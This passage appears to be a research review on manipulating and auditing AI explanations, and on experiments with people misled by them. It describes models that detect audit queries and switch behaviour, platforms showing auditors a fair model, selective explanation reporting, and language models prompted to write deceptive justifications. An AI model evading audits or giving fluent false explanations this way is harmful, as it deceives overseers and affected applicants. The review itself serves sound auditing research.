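### The choice among many models

Sharma and colleagues studied X-hacking, a form of manipulation in which every calculation can be correct. Different models often predict equally well while relying on different features. A provider can build many models, look at their explanations, and keep one whose explanation it likes. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical analyses and reporting only those that give a desired result.

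They tried it on 23 public datasets using software that builds and compares models automatically. For each dataset, they began with a standard model and noted its most important feature according to SHAP. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but did not have that feature in its top three. A search aimed at both goals found one within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them and 55 minutes for the German credit data. In a longer experiment, they spent 12 hours trying to reduce the importance of each of 92 features, and failed for 20 of them.

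X-hacking can also reverse the direction of an effect. In data on heart disease, some models suggested that being taller lowered the risk, while the standard model and others suggested that height raised it or made no difference. An analyst could publish one of the models in which height lowered the risk and leave out the rest.

A feature is vulnerable to this manipulation if other features carry much of the same information, as take-home pay does for gross pay. According to Sharma and colleagues, the manipulation always reduces accuracy if all the features are independent, which is unlikely in a lender's records.

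Whether X-hacking produces a misleading explanation depends on what the reader concludes. Suppose the bank picks a model that infers gender from shopping habits, because SHAP then gives gender itself a low number. The number may be faithful to the model the bank uses, but a woman who takes it to mean that her gender made no difference will be misled. When a scientific paper is X-hacked, the reader's false belief is about the world, for instance that height protects against heart disease.

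A bank can also leave the model unchanged and report only the most convenient of several true counterfactual explanations, as in Hinns and colleagues' example of cherry-picking.

### Regrouped features and swapped scores

Two recent demonstrations manipulate explanations without using a special model or choosing among models. One, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025), changes only how the explanation groups people's details. In its invented example, a lender wrongly refuses Ann, who is 30, a loan. SHAP gives her age high importance because few of the lender's applicants are that young. If the lender replaces exact ages with "under 50" and "50 and above", Ann falls into a common group and her age seems to matter much less.

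They tested this on census data from Virginia. When age was the most important feature, grouping it into bands often lowered its rank by three to five places, and in some cases its rank changed by as much as 20. Merging white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts often group ages and merge small categories for good reasons, so an auditor would struggle to prove that a lender had done so to hide something.

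In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) considered someone who can alter a model's scores after it produces them, such as a reseller or whoever runs its reporting system. This person needs to know each individual's score and protected group, but nothing about how the model works. Repeatedly swapping scores between people who are close in the ranking can make two groups look more equal without changing the overall set of scores. On data about 520 patients in Bangladesh, one version of this method reduced the gap between men and women from 0.47 to about zero, and SHAP's value for gender also fell to effectively zero.

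There is less evidence for this method. Khan and Khan tried six versions of it on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, where the original gap was only 0.06, and five of them made the gap larger. If the swaps affect only the reports, the auditor sees false records while the discrimination continues. If people receive the swapped scores, the gap between the groups does shrink, but individuals get scores that belong to someone else.

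### Whether providers do this in practice

All these experiments used public data and models that the researchers had built themselves. The models for which LIME missed the true factor in 100% of cases, for example, were designed to make it fail. The success rates therefore show what a dishonest provider could achieve, but they don't measure how many providers are dishonest.

Sharma and colleagues say they present no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild", and none of the other demonstrations exposed a company manipulating its explanations. The absence of such cases from these papers is weak evidence that manipulation does not happen, because a successfully manipulated explanation looks like an ordinary one and few outsiders can examine the model behind it.

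Some methods would also be much easier to uncover than others. A model that recognises tests contains a component with no honest purpose, which an employee could reveal or a court could order the company to disclose. A bank that tried thirty models and kept the most convenient, or that grouped ages into bands, can defend each choice as normal practice. If manipulation occurs, these less conspicuous methods are probably more common, since they need no special software and carry less risk.

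## Whether an outside auditor can detect a misleading explanation

Whether an outsider could catch a bank giving misleading explanations depends mostly on what the bank lets them see. An applicant usually sees one letter, but a group of applicants can compare theirs, and a regulator may be able to send the bank's model invented applications or inspect its code.

### A single explanation

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote AI system cannot tell whether it is misleading. Similarly, a nightclub bouncer might turn a man away because of his skin colour but tell him that the problem is his white shoes. The man can see that his shoes are white, but he doesn't know whether the bouncer admits other people in white shoes.

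They made lying as hard as they could. In their model, every explanation has to be true of the applicant, fit the decision she received, and follow from a rule of the form "if these things are true, the answer is no". A bank that discriminates against women can still deceive her:

1. It runs its real model, which uses gender, and refuses her.
2. It builds a second model that ignores gender and also refuses her.
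3. It explains the second model and sends her that explanation with the refusal.

Step 2 is easy because the two models have to agree about only one applicant. For yes-or-no decisions, exactly half of all possible models that ignore gender agree with the real model about her. If the real model is a decision tree, the bank can cut out every question about gender, keep the branches the woman would have followed, and explain the remaining tree. An honest bank could have sent her the same letter, so she cannot tell whether hers is honest.

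Two applicants may be able to detect a misleading explanation by comparing their applications and decisions. If they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions, the model must be using a forbidden one. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, but in the worst case a tester would have to try every possible application to find one.

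Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare these contradictory pairs are with 30 small neural networks trained on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four attributes as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined attribute for sex and marital status. They then replaced one customer's values with another's. Changing all four at once altered 4.25% of decisions, and changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. At those rates, a tester needs about 107 and 1,700 pairs, respectively, for a 99% chance of finding at least one contradiction. The paper reports 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. A regulator could easily submit that many applications, but a single applicant probably couldn't, especially since a provider can limit each person's queries.

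### Explanations pooled by many people

A consumer group could collect letters from thousands of applicants and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many letters the group would need. Their auditor has the details, decisions and explanations of randomly chosen people, and cannot query the model further.

Here, an explanation means a region of similar cases together with a simple rule for how the model behaves there. Anchors fit this definition exactly. For example, an anchor might be that the model always refuses people with incomes under £20,000 and debts over £10,000. LIME and gradient methods fit more loosely. They give a straight-line rule, but the provider may not disclose the neighbourhood it applies to. SHAP does not fit, because its values do not define a region or a rule.

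To check consistency, the auditor takes each letter, finds the other applicants who fall in its region, and counts how often the rule's result differs from the decision they received. She decides in advance what error rate to accept, say 10%, and estimates the share of all explanations that exceed it.

This works only if the regions contain other applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality as the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation covers. If that region covers 1% of applicants, about ten of every thousand letters should belong to people in it. If it covers one person in a million, 100,000 letters will probably include nobody else to check the explanation against.

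Suppose the auditor wants to know the share of bad explanations to within one percentage point, and will tolerate a 1% relative error in applying her 10% limit. Write $\epsilon = 0.01$ for both tolerances and $\lambda$ for the locality. Whatever procedure she uses, there is some model, with explanations of that locality, for which her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if she has no more than

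$$n=\frac{1}{2592\,\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-8\epsilon}}$$

letters. The number grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and $\lambda$ can shrink very quickly as the number of features rises. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with an artificial population spread over three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A straight-line rule fits a curved boundary only over a small area. For a person on the outer sphere, such a rule is therefore either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. Putting regions of that size into the formula gives the following numbers.

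| Features | Largest region | Number of letters that is still too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 person in 19,683 | about 340 |
| 20 | 1 person in 1.2 billion | about 8.4 million |
| 30 | 1 person in 69 trillion | about 207 billion |

The table combines two results about slightly different kinds of explanation, both for unfavourable cases, so it shows how fast the problem can grow but is not a forecast for any particular lender. Real applicants also cluster more than points on a sphere do. The check works when the regions are reasonably large. To run it, the auditor splits the letters into two groups and tests the explanations in one against the decisions in the other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors could pass such an audit on tables with few features, but they expect explanations of images to be far too local.

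Even explanations that pass the check may be misleading. The explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof named the wrong feature but matched every decision, so it would pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit complex models this way, and that someone with more access has to do it.

### Free querying of the model

An auditor who can submit invented applications can create similar people instead of waiting for them to apply. But the model may treat invented people differently from real ones, as Slack and colleagues' models did to fool LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a way to detect such models from their yes-or-no decisions alone.

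Their auditor needs her own collection of realistic cases. For any application, she finds the 15 most similar realistic cases and compares the model's decisions about them with its decision about this one. The application's score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the furthest of the 15 that got the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the furthest that got the opposite one. If all 15 got the same decision, the score is 1. A low score means that the decision is out of line with those about similar people. The auditor calculates scores for realistic cases and for the altered copies that LIME or SHAP creates. If the model switches to a different rule for the copies, many of them will get low scores, and a gap will open between the two sets.

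Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on the same three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, with five disguised models for each explanation method. They caught every disguised model and raised no false alarms. With SHAP, the gap was at least 0.12 for disguised models and no more than zero for undisguised ones. With LIME, the lowest gap for a disguised model was 0.12 and the highest for an undisguised one was 0.11, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated trials. LIME's copies are less realistic, so even an undisguised model makes odd-looking decisions about them. The perfect score for LIME is also less impressive because an auditor would have to choose her threshold before she knew which models were disguised.

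The software can use the same scores to repair an explanation. It discards low-scoring copies, generates replacements, and runs LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. In one test on the defendants' data, the manipulation had reduced the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31. The repair was less successful in one test on American communities, where it did not return race to first place in the LIME explanations.

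Carmichael and Scheirer point out that realistic data can be expensive to collect and that a burst of strange queries might alert the provider. They did not test a provider that cheats only occasionally. Their method also detects only one kind of deception. A network retrained to hide its use of gender applies the same rule to every input, so there may be no difference between how it treats realistic data and how it treats strange queries. A repaired LIME explanation still has LIME's ordinary faults.

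If the provider has published a short list of rules in place of its model, the auditor can compare how well the rules match the model for each group of people, a method Hinns and colleagues describe from earlier work. A much worse match for women than for men suggests fairwashing, but some difference is inevitable because no substitute is perfect. Aïvodji and colleagues expect detection to be difficult in practice. They propose measuring the risk instead, by calculating the range of fairness a substitute could show while still matching the model closely. If that range is wide, a fair-looking list of rules is weak evidence that the model is fair.

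### Access to the model and the explanation software

Selective reporting is hard to detect even when the auditor has the code. In a study of cherry-picked counterfactuals, Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider whose model predicts incomes from census data. The provider secretly avoids any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. For each person, it runs a counterfactual program ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), then reports one of the ten results. The auditor has the model, the program, the seeds and the rule the provider claims to have used to choose the result.

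Whether the auditor catches the provider depends on the provider's stated rule for choosing which counterfactual to report. When the provider claimed to report the one closest to the person's real details, she reran the program and found closer ones that it had left out. When it claimed to report the one that changed the fewest features, many candidates tied, and she found nothing wrong for the first ten people she checked. The first 100 people included eight for whom the provider had passed over a better explanation. A dishonest provider is therefore harder to catch when its rule is vague, especially if the auditor checks only a few people.

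Without the seeds, the auditor can only compare the general quality of the explanations with that of an honest provider's. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 comparisons between honest and cherry-picked explanations, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of them, the cherry-picked explanations changed fewer features than the honest ones, so they looked better by that measure. This can happen because the program stops at the first change that works, and banning some features can by chance steer it towards simpler changes.

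An auditor who has only the explanations, and can assume nothing about the model, cannot detect a misleading one. Hinns and colleagues proved that under these conditions any explanation could be the best one for some model and some explanation method. The auditor can sometimes detect a misleading explanation if the provider has claimed that its model is simple. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear model, but its letters to applicants imply that men need an income above €50,000 and women need one below it. No linear model can produce both rules, so either the lender's claim about its model or its letters must be wrong.

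Even an auditor with full access sees only what the provider chooses to disclose. The auditor can rerun the declared procedure to confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but cannot rule out that the provider also tried other seeds, rules or models without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues would therefore restrict these choices in advance, for example by making providers declare their seeds and having each industry agree on a ranking rule.

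### Cryptographic proofs about a secret model

Many companies keep their models secret for commercial or legal reasons. A company could therefore use one model to refuse an applicant and explain a different one, and outsiders couldn't tell. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that rules out this kind of swap without revealing the model.

Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its model by publishing a short code calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. Each decision then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets the applicant's computer confirm, without learning the weights, that both the decision and its LIME explanation came from the committed model, with settings fixed in advance. The bank cannot choose a convenient set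 of altered copies of the application for LIME, because the copies depend on two random numbers, one that the bank committed to earlier and one that the applicant supplies.

Proving every step of LIME this way would be very slow, so the bank skips the fitting steps and proves only that the resulting linear model is close to the best possible fit. A companion calculation gives a lower bound on any linear model's error, including LIME's penalty for complexity. If the bank's figure is close to that bound, the fit must be nearly optimal.

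| Model and method | Time to create a proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

BorderLIME first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and then explains the model's behavior around that case. This avoids the empty explanation that LIME gives when every altered copy of the original case gets the same decision.

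These computing demands seem manageable for a loan decision, but the models were tiny. The networks had two layers of 16 units each, the forests had five or six trees, and LIME used 300 altered copies. Yadav and colleagues ran the tests on a server with 64 processors. A lender whose model contains hundreds of trees should expect to need considerably more computation.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME described the model faithfully. If the model is too irregular for a straight line to fit, the applicant gets a correctly computed explanation that is still wrong. The bank can also commit to a model designed to mislead, such as one retrained so that gender ranks low in every explanation. Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a separate proof of how the bank trained the model. They present their system as one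 necessary part of a trustworthy explanation, alongside faithfulness and resistance to manipulation.

### Testing the decisions instead

An auditor can check for discrimination by ignoring the explanations and testing the decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan's contradictory pairs already work this way, since identifying one requires only two applications and the decisions on them. Suppose a model approves 50% of applications when the applicant is a man and 40% of the same applications when the applicant is a woman, and never approves only the woman's version. One pair in ten then shows the bias, and an auditor who tests 44 pairs has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. Manipulating LIME or choosing a convenient counterfactual wouldn't help the bank, because the auditor never looks at the explanations.

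Paired tests can miss discrimination, though, if the model infers gender from shopping habits, because changing the stated gender alone then makes no difference. Comparing the approval rates of actual men and women would reveal the gap. American employment regulators use a rule of this kind, treating a group's rate as suspect if it is below 80% of another's. The bank may then attribute the gap to legitimate differences, as the company did in Laberge and colleagues' scenario, and the auditor has to investigate further.

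Direct testing also fails if the provider can tell who is asking. European rules require large platforms to open their systems to audits, and in practice a platform may do this through a special interface that it runs itself. It could then use a fair model on this interface and a discriminatory one for the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who uses only the interface cannot detect the switch, however many queries she makes, as long as the answers there meet the fairness standard.

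She needs a second source that the platform does not control, such as the results that ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. She may, for example, have to guess users' gender from their first names. If she is right 94.2% of the time, an honest platform will still produce apparent mismatches in 5.8% of comparisons. If the platform has altered 10% of its answers, the mismatch rate rises to

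$$0.10 \times 0.942 + 0.90 \times 0.058 \approx 14.6\%.$$

In 127 comparisons she should therefore see about 19 mismatches instead of 7. In an experiment on census data with guesses of this accuracy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70% of the time using 750 queries, 127 of which were such comparisons. The auditor must measure the accuracy of her guesses from independent data, such as a census. If she relies on the platform's figure, the platform can pass off its manipulation as her error.

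These tests need far less data than an audit of pooled explanations, but they are narrower. For example, a bank could treat men and women identically and still give a refused applicant the wrong reason. An auditor with query access can check the stated reason by changing that factor in her application and resubmitting it.

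## Experiments on whether people are misled

A misleading explanation does little harm if readers recognize that it is misleading. To test whether they do, researchers have shown people explanations with known faults and then asked them for a judgment or decision.

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match every decision and still name the wrong feature. To test whether people are misled, they first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail stays and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

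They also produced three explanations of the model, each of which matched 97% to 99% of its decisions. Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender listed? | Welcome factors listed? | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
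| The real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The students seem to have judged the model mainly by whether its explanation mentioned race and gender, and the reasons they gave support this. Listing factors they approved of did not make up for listing race. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway.

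Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is probably one student in eleven. Even so, the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance, though the gap between 70% and 88% could come from one or two students. The students also only answered a question and didn't have to decide anyone's bail.

The six remaining students used an interactive tool that let them explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The tool also gave accurate answers, whereas a company that wanted to hide its use of race would presumably not let customers ask about it.

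### Accurate but irrelevant detail

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether people can be misled when every item in an explanation is correct. Their model predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, while a model that predicted a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time. Explanations that hid race misled the students in the experiment about which features the model used.

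In the experiment, 83 people each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged who would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Some people also saw figures on the model's accuracy. Others saw those figures plus charts comparing the candidate with everyone else in the data, and short profiles of three similar candidates. These short profiles included the candidates' real exam results. If they had included the model's predictions instead, people might have noticed that it predicted every Black man would fail.

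People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also had a higher rate of overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong (89.3%, compared with 75.3%). They scored an average of 25.3 on a trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for the people who saw the least.

The extra detail seems to have drawn attention away from the discrimination. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least detail mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody correctly identified what the model used. The full display included charts of features the model did not use, such as grades, and readers could easily mistake those features for the basis of its decisions.

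Ratings of fairness changed less. The groups differed significantly on racial fairness. The group that saw the least rated it 3.9 out of 7, and both other groups rated it 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on gender bias, bias in general or ethics, but groups of under 30 people are too small to reveal modest differences. The charts and the similar candidates always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them had the effect.

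Correll and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme model, but they based parts of the display on real explanation tools. A lender could produce a similar display without meaning to deceive anyone, by adding whatever its software offers. People also trusted the unlabelled numbers from Ehsan and Riedl's robots too much, which shows the same danger on a smaller scale.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

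Both of these experiments concern false beliefs about a model. An explanation can also leave its reader with a false belief about the world. The bank's letter misdescribes the model if it wrongly names the refused woman's income as the deciding factor, but a false claim that people in her occupation usually default misdescribes the world, even if the model relied on that claim. Language models have made this second kind of error much more common, because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, whether or not the justification reflects how they reached the answer.

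*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI explanations mislead people about news headlines. 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. To get deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because" for false headlines and "This is false because" for true ones.

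A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, a little under half the effect of the verdict alone.

An explanation counted as illogical if the verdict would not follow from it even if everything in it were true. Illogical explanations were less effective for false headlines, leaving belief 0.35 points lower than logical ones did. This difference roughly cancels the added effect of giving an explanation with a wrong verdict. For true headlines, the difference between illogical and logical explanations was not statistically significant. Readers may therefore be better at rejecting a bad argument for something false than a bad argument against something true.

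People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. Part of the difference may arise because people who already believe a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it.

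In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a more recent language model and harder material. They gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had a language model write explanations in many styles, then discarded the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

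In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, not a significant difference. When they relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-equal scores probably overstate the danger. People who could tell that an answer was wrong would tend to say they had used their own knowledge, which removes their ratings from the comparison. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.4 points higher for right answers, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well, and their ability to do so depended heavily on the question.

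| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

People trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones in business and medicine and, by a small margin, on the hardest questions. The most persuasive explanations tended to cite studies or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and sympathy usually worked less well. This weakens the advice to look for evidence and a measured tone, since a language model can supply both for a false answer.

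When an answer was wrong, participants with degrees reduced their trust more than those with less education, and people over 24 reduced theirs more than younger people. People who started out with strong trust in AI also lowered their trust rating for wrong answers, from 5.78 to 4.61, but they still trusted those answers more than other participants did.

Two features of the design limit how well these figures apply to ordinary use. Participants never had to answer the questions themselves or face the consequences of a mistake. Three-quarters of the AI's answers were also wrong, far more than people would tolerate from a real product. Average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 during the session, but people who use an AI that is nearly always right get less practice at doubting it.

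### Overreliance on ordinary explanations

People can also follow bad advice when nobody has tampered with the explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that many earlier studies found people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice, but that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results, even an explanation they don't understand.

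Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Participants earned money for each correct answer and could not reach the top bonuses on the reviews just by copying the AI. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For many of the reviews, LIME provided this by highlighting the most influential words.

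The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, people accepted the AI's advice more often when they saw an explanation of the recommended answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. This improved their results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

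Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did 5% better with an explanation of its answer than without one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot these mistakes, and that seeing several obvious ones taught them to rely on the AI less.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. Replacing the software's highlights with ones a researcher had chosen by hand did not significantly improve accuracy. Another version showed evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

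For the logic questions, unlike the reviews, no software could explain the AI's answers, so the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones. Like Danry and colleagues' participants, people who followed a wrong argument were misled about the question rather than about how the AI worked.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

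*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the advice in that study was always correct. The study could therefore show that explanations encourage people to accept good advice, but not whether they would also have accepted bad advice. Any experiment on explanations needs some cases in which the AI is wrong, because otherwise an explanation that merely persuades will look helpful.

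### When explanations reduce overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who follow an AI without checking it are often making a sensible choice about effort. Suppose an AI answers a question about a long passage and explains its answer in a paragraph. To check the explanation, a person has to read the passage, which she would have had to do without the AI. The explanation saves her no effort, so she may as well accept the answer or ignore the AI. She would have a reason to check if the explanation made a mistake quick to find.

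In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In easy mazes, people accepted its wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in much of the earlier research. In harder mazes, people who got an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got only the answer. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made the explanation easier to understand, and when they paid more for a correct solution. In the final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

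A maze suits this theory because anyone can see whether a route reaches the exit. The woman the bank refused cannot check her letter this way, because she cannot run the bank's model. A shorter or clearer letter would be easier to read but no easier to verify.

An alternative is to force people to think, for instance by making them wait before seeing the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

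Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to show why effort matters so much. They imagine a perfectly rational doctor who can see everything about a patient that the AI used, along with its prediction, and who knows how often each combination of facts goes with the disease. Software calculates the explanation from those same facts and that prediction, so the doctor could have worked it out herself. It therefore cannot improve her decisions:

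$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}.$$

Here $R$ is the best average result anyone could achieve with the listed information, $X$ is the facts of the case, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Z$ is the explanation. In this setting, explanations can help only because real doctors do not make full use of the information they have. A good explanation directs their attention or saves them work. The refused woman, by contrast, knows very little about how the bank's model behaves, so even a rational applicant in her position could learn something from a faithful letter.

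Guo and colleagues recommend estimating how much room for improvement a task offers before testing explanations on people. In their example, a doctor uses chest X-rays to decide on a biopsy. An ideal decision-maker who used the X-rays would do about 25% better than one who ignored them. LIME and SHAP explanations carried much less of the useful information, so a doctor who looked only at the explanation would lose most of that benefit. For evidence from real people, they cite a meta-analysis of research on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

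### Stated trust and actual decisions

Much of the evidence about explanations comes from asking people questions such as "Do you trust this system?", but their answers are a poor guide to what they do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Each person guessed for ten songs, saw predictions that supposedly came from an AI, and could then change their guesses. The researchers made sure the predictions were right only half the time.

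Half the participants also received a bogus explanation of each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to write a justification as if that line had mattered most. Seven of the 40 people who saw these explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none.

This difference is not statistically significant. The people who later saw explanations had also made better initial guesses, getting 70% right compared with 63% in the other group, so they had less reason to change their minds. The experiment does not show that bogus explanations made people less likely to change their minds, but there is also no sign that they persuaded people.

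By contrast, among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen bogus explanations reported more trust, with a median score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those who had not. Most of the people the researchers asked also found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. None of them remarked that some explanations mentioned things the AI had supposedly never received, such as the singer's delivery.

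Spillner and colleagues suggest that people stuck to their guesses because they had committed to them before seeing the AI's. That can't be the whole reason, since Danry and colleagues' participants also gave an initial rating and then changed it considerably. People may feel more confident in their taste in songs than in their knowledge of the news.

The opposite mismatch, in which behaviour changes but opinions don't, is more worrying. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) deliberately produced it across four tasks: predicting people's incomes, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text.

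1. They recorded how 272 people made decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation and an explanation, which came from LIME or SHAP or was an altered version of one.
2. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict what a person would decide. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.
3. For each new case, they adjusted the numbers in the explanation until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the numbers still had to support it overall.
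4. They showed the adjusted explanations to new participants and compared their decisions with those of people who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations.

One version was designed to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. It worked to a significant extent. In the income and reoffending tasks, the groups differed more in how often people wrongly answered "yes", such as predicting that someone would reoffend when they did not. In the task on biased text, the groups differed more in how often people wrongly answered "no". The effect on judgments of toxic text was weaker.

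In most of the tasks, participants' ratings of the adjusted and real explanations did not differ significantly for usefulness, transparency and several other qualities. Li and Yin did not need access to the AI whose decisions they were explaining. A company that supplies only the screen on which staff read the AI's advice could adjust explanations in the same way if it had records of how staff had responded in the past.

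Li and Yin also used the technique to steer people towards decisions that were probably correct. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, and again people rated the explanations no differently. The helpful explanations were no more faithful than the harmful ones, since the software chose the numbers in both for their effect on the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined a system whose false explanations improve decisions, and Li and Yin came close to building one. An organisation that cares only about accuracy might welcome such a system, but a defendant who wanted to know why the model rated him as dangerous would still get a false answer.

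Satisfaction can also rise without any change in performance. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, 63% of people who saw hand-written explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found its help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence figure. The two groups were about equally accurate. The review of medical imaging describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one type of saliency map highly for trust and clarity, but these ratings don't measure whether the maps would improve a diagnosis.

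### Readers and tasks that remain untested

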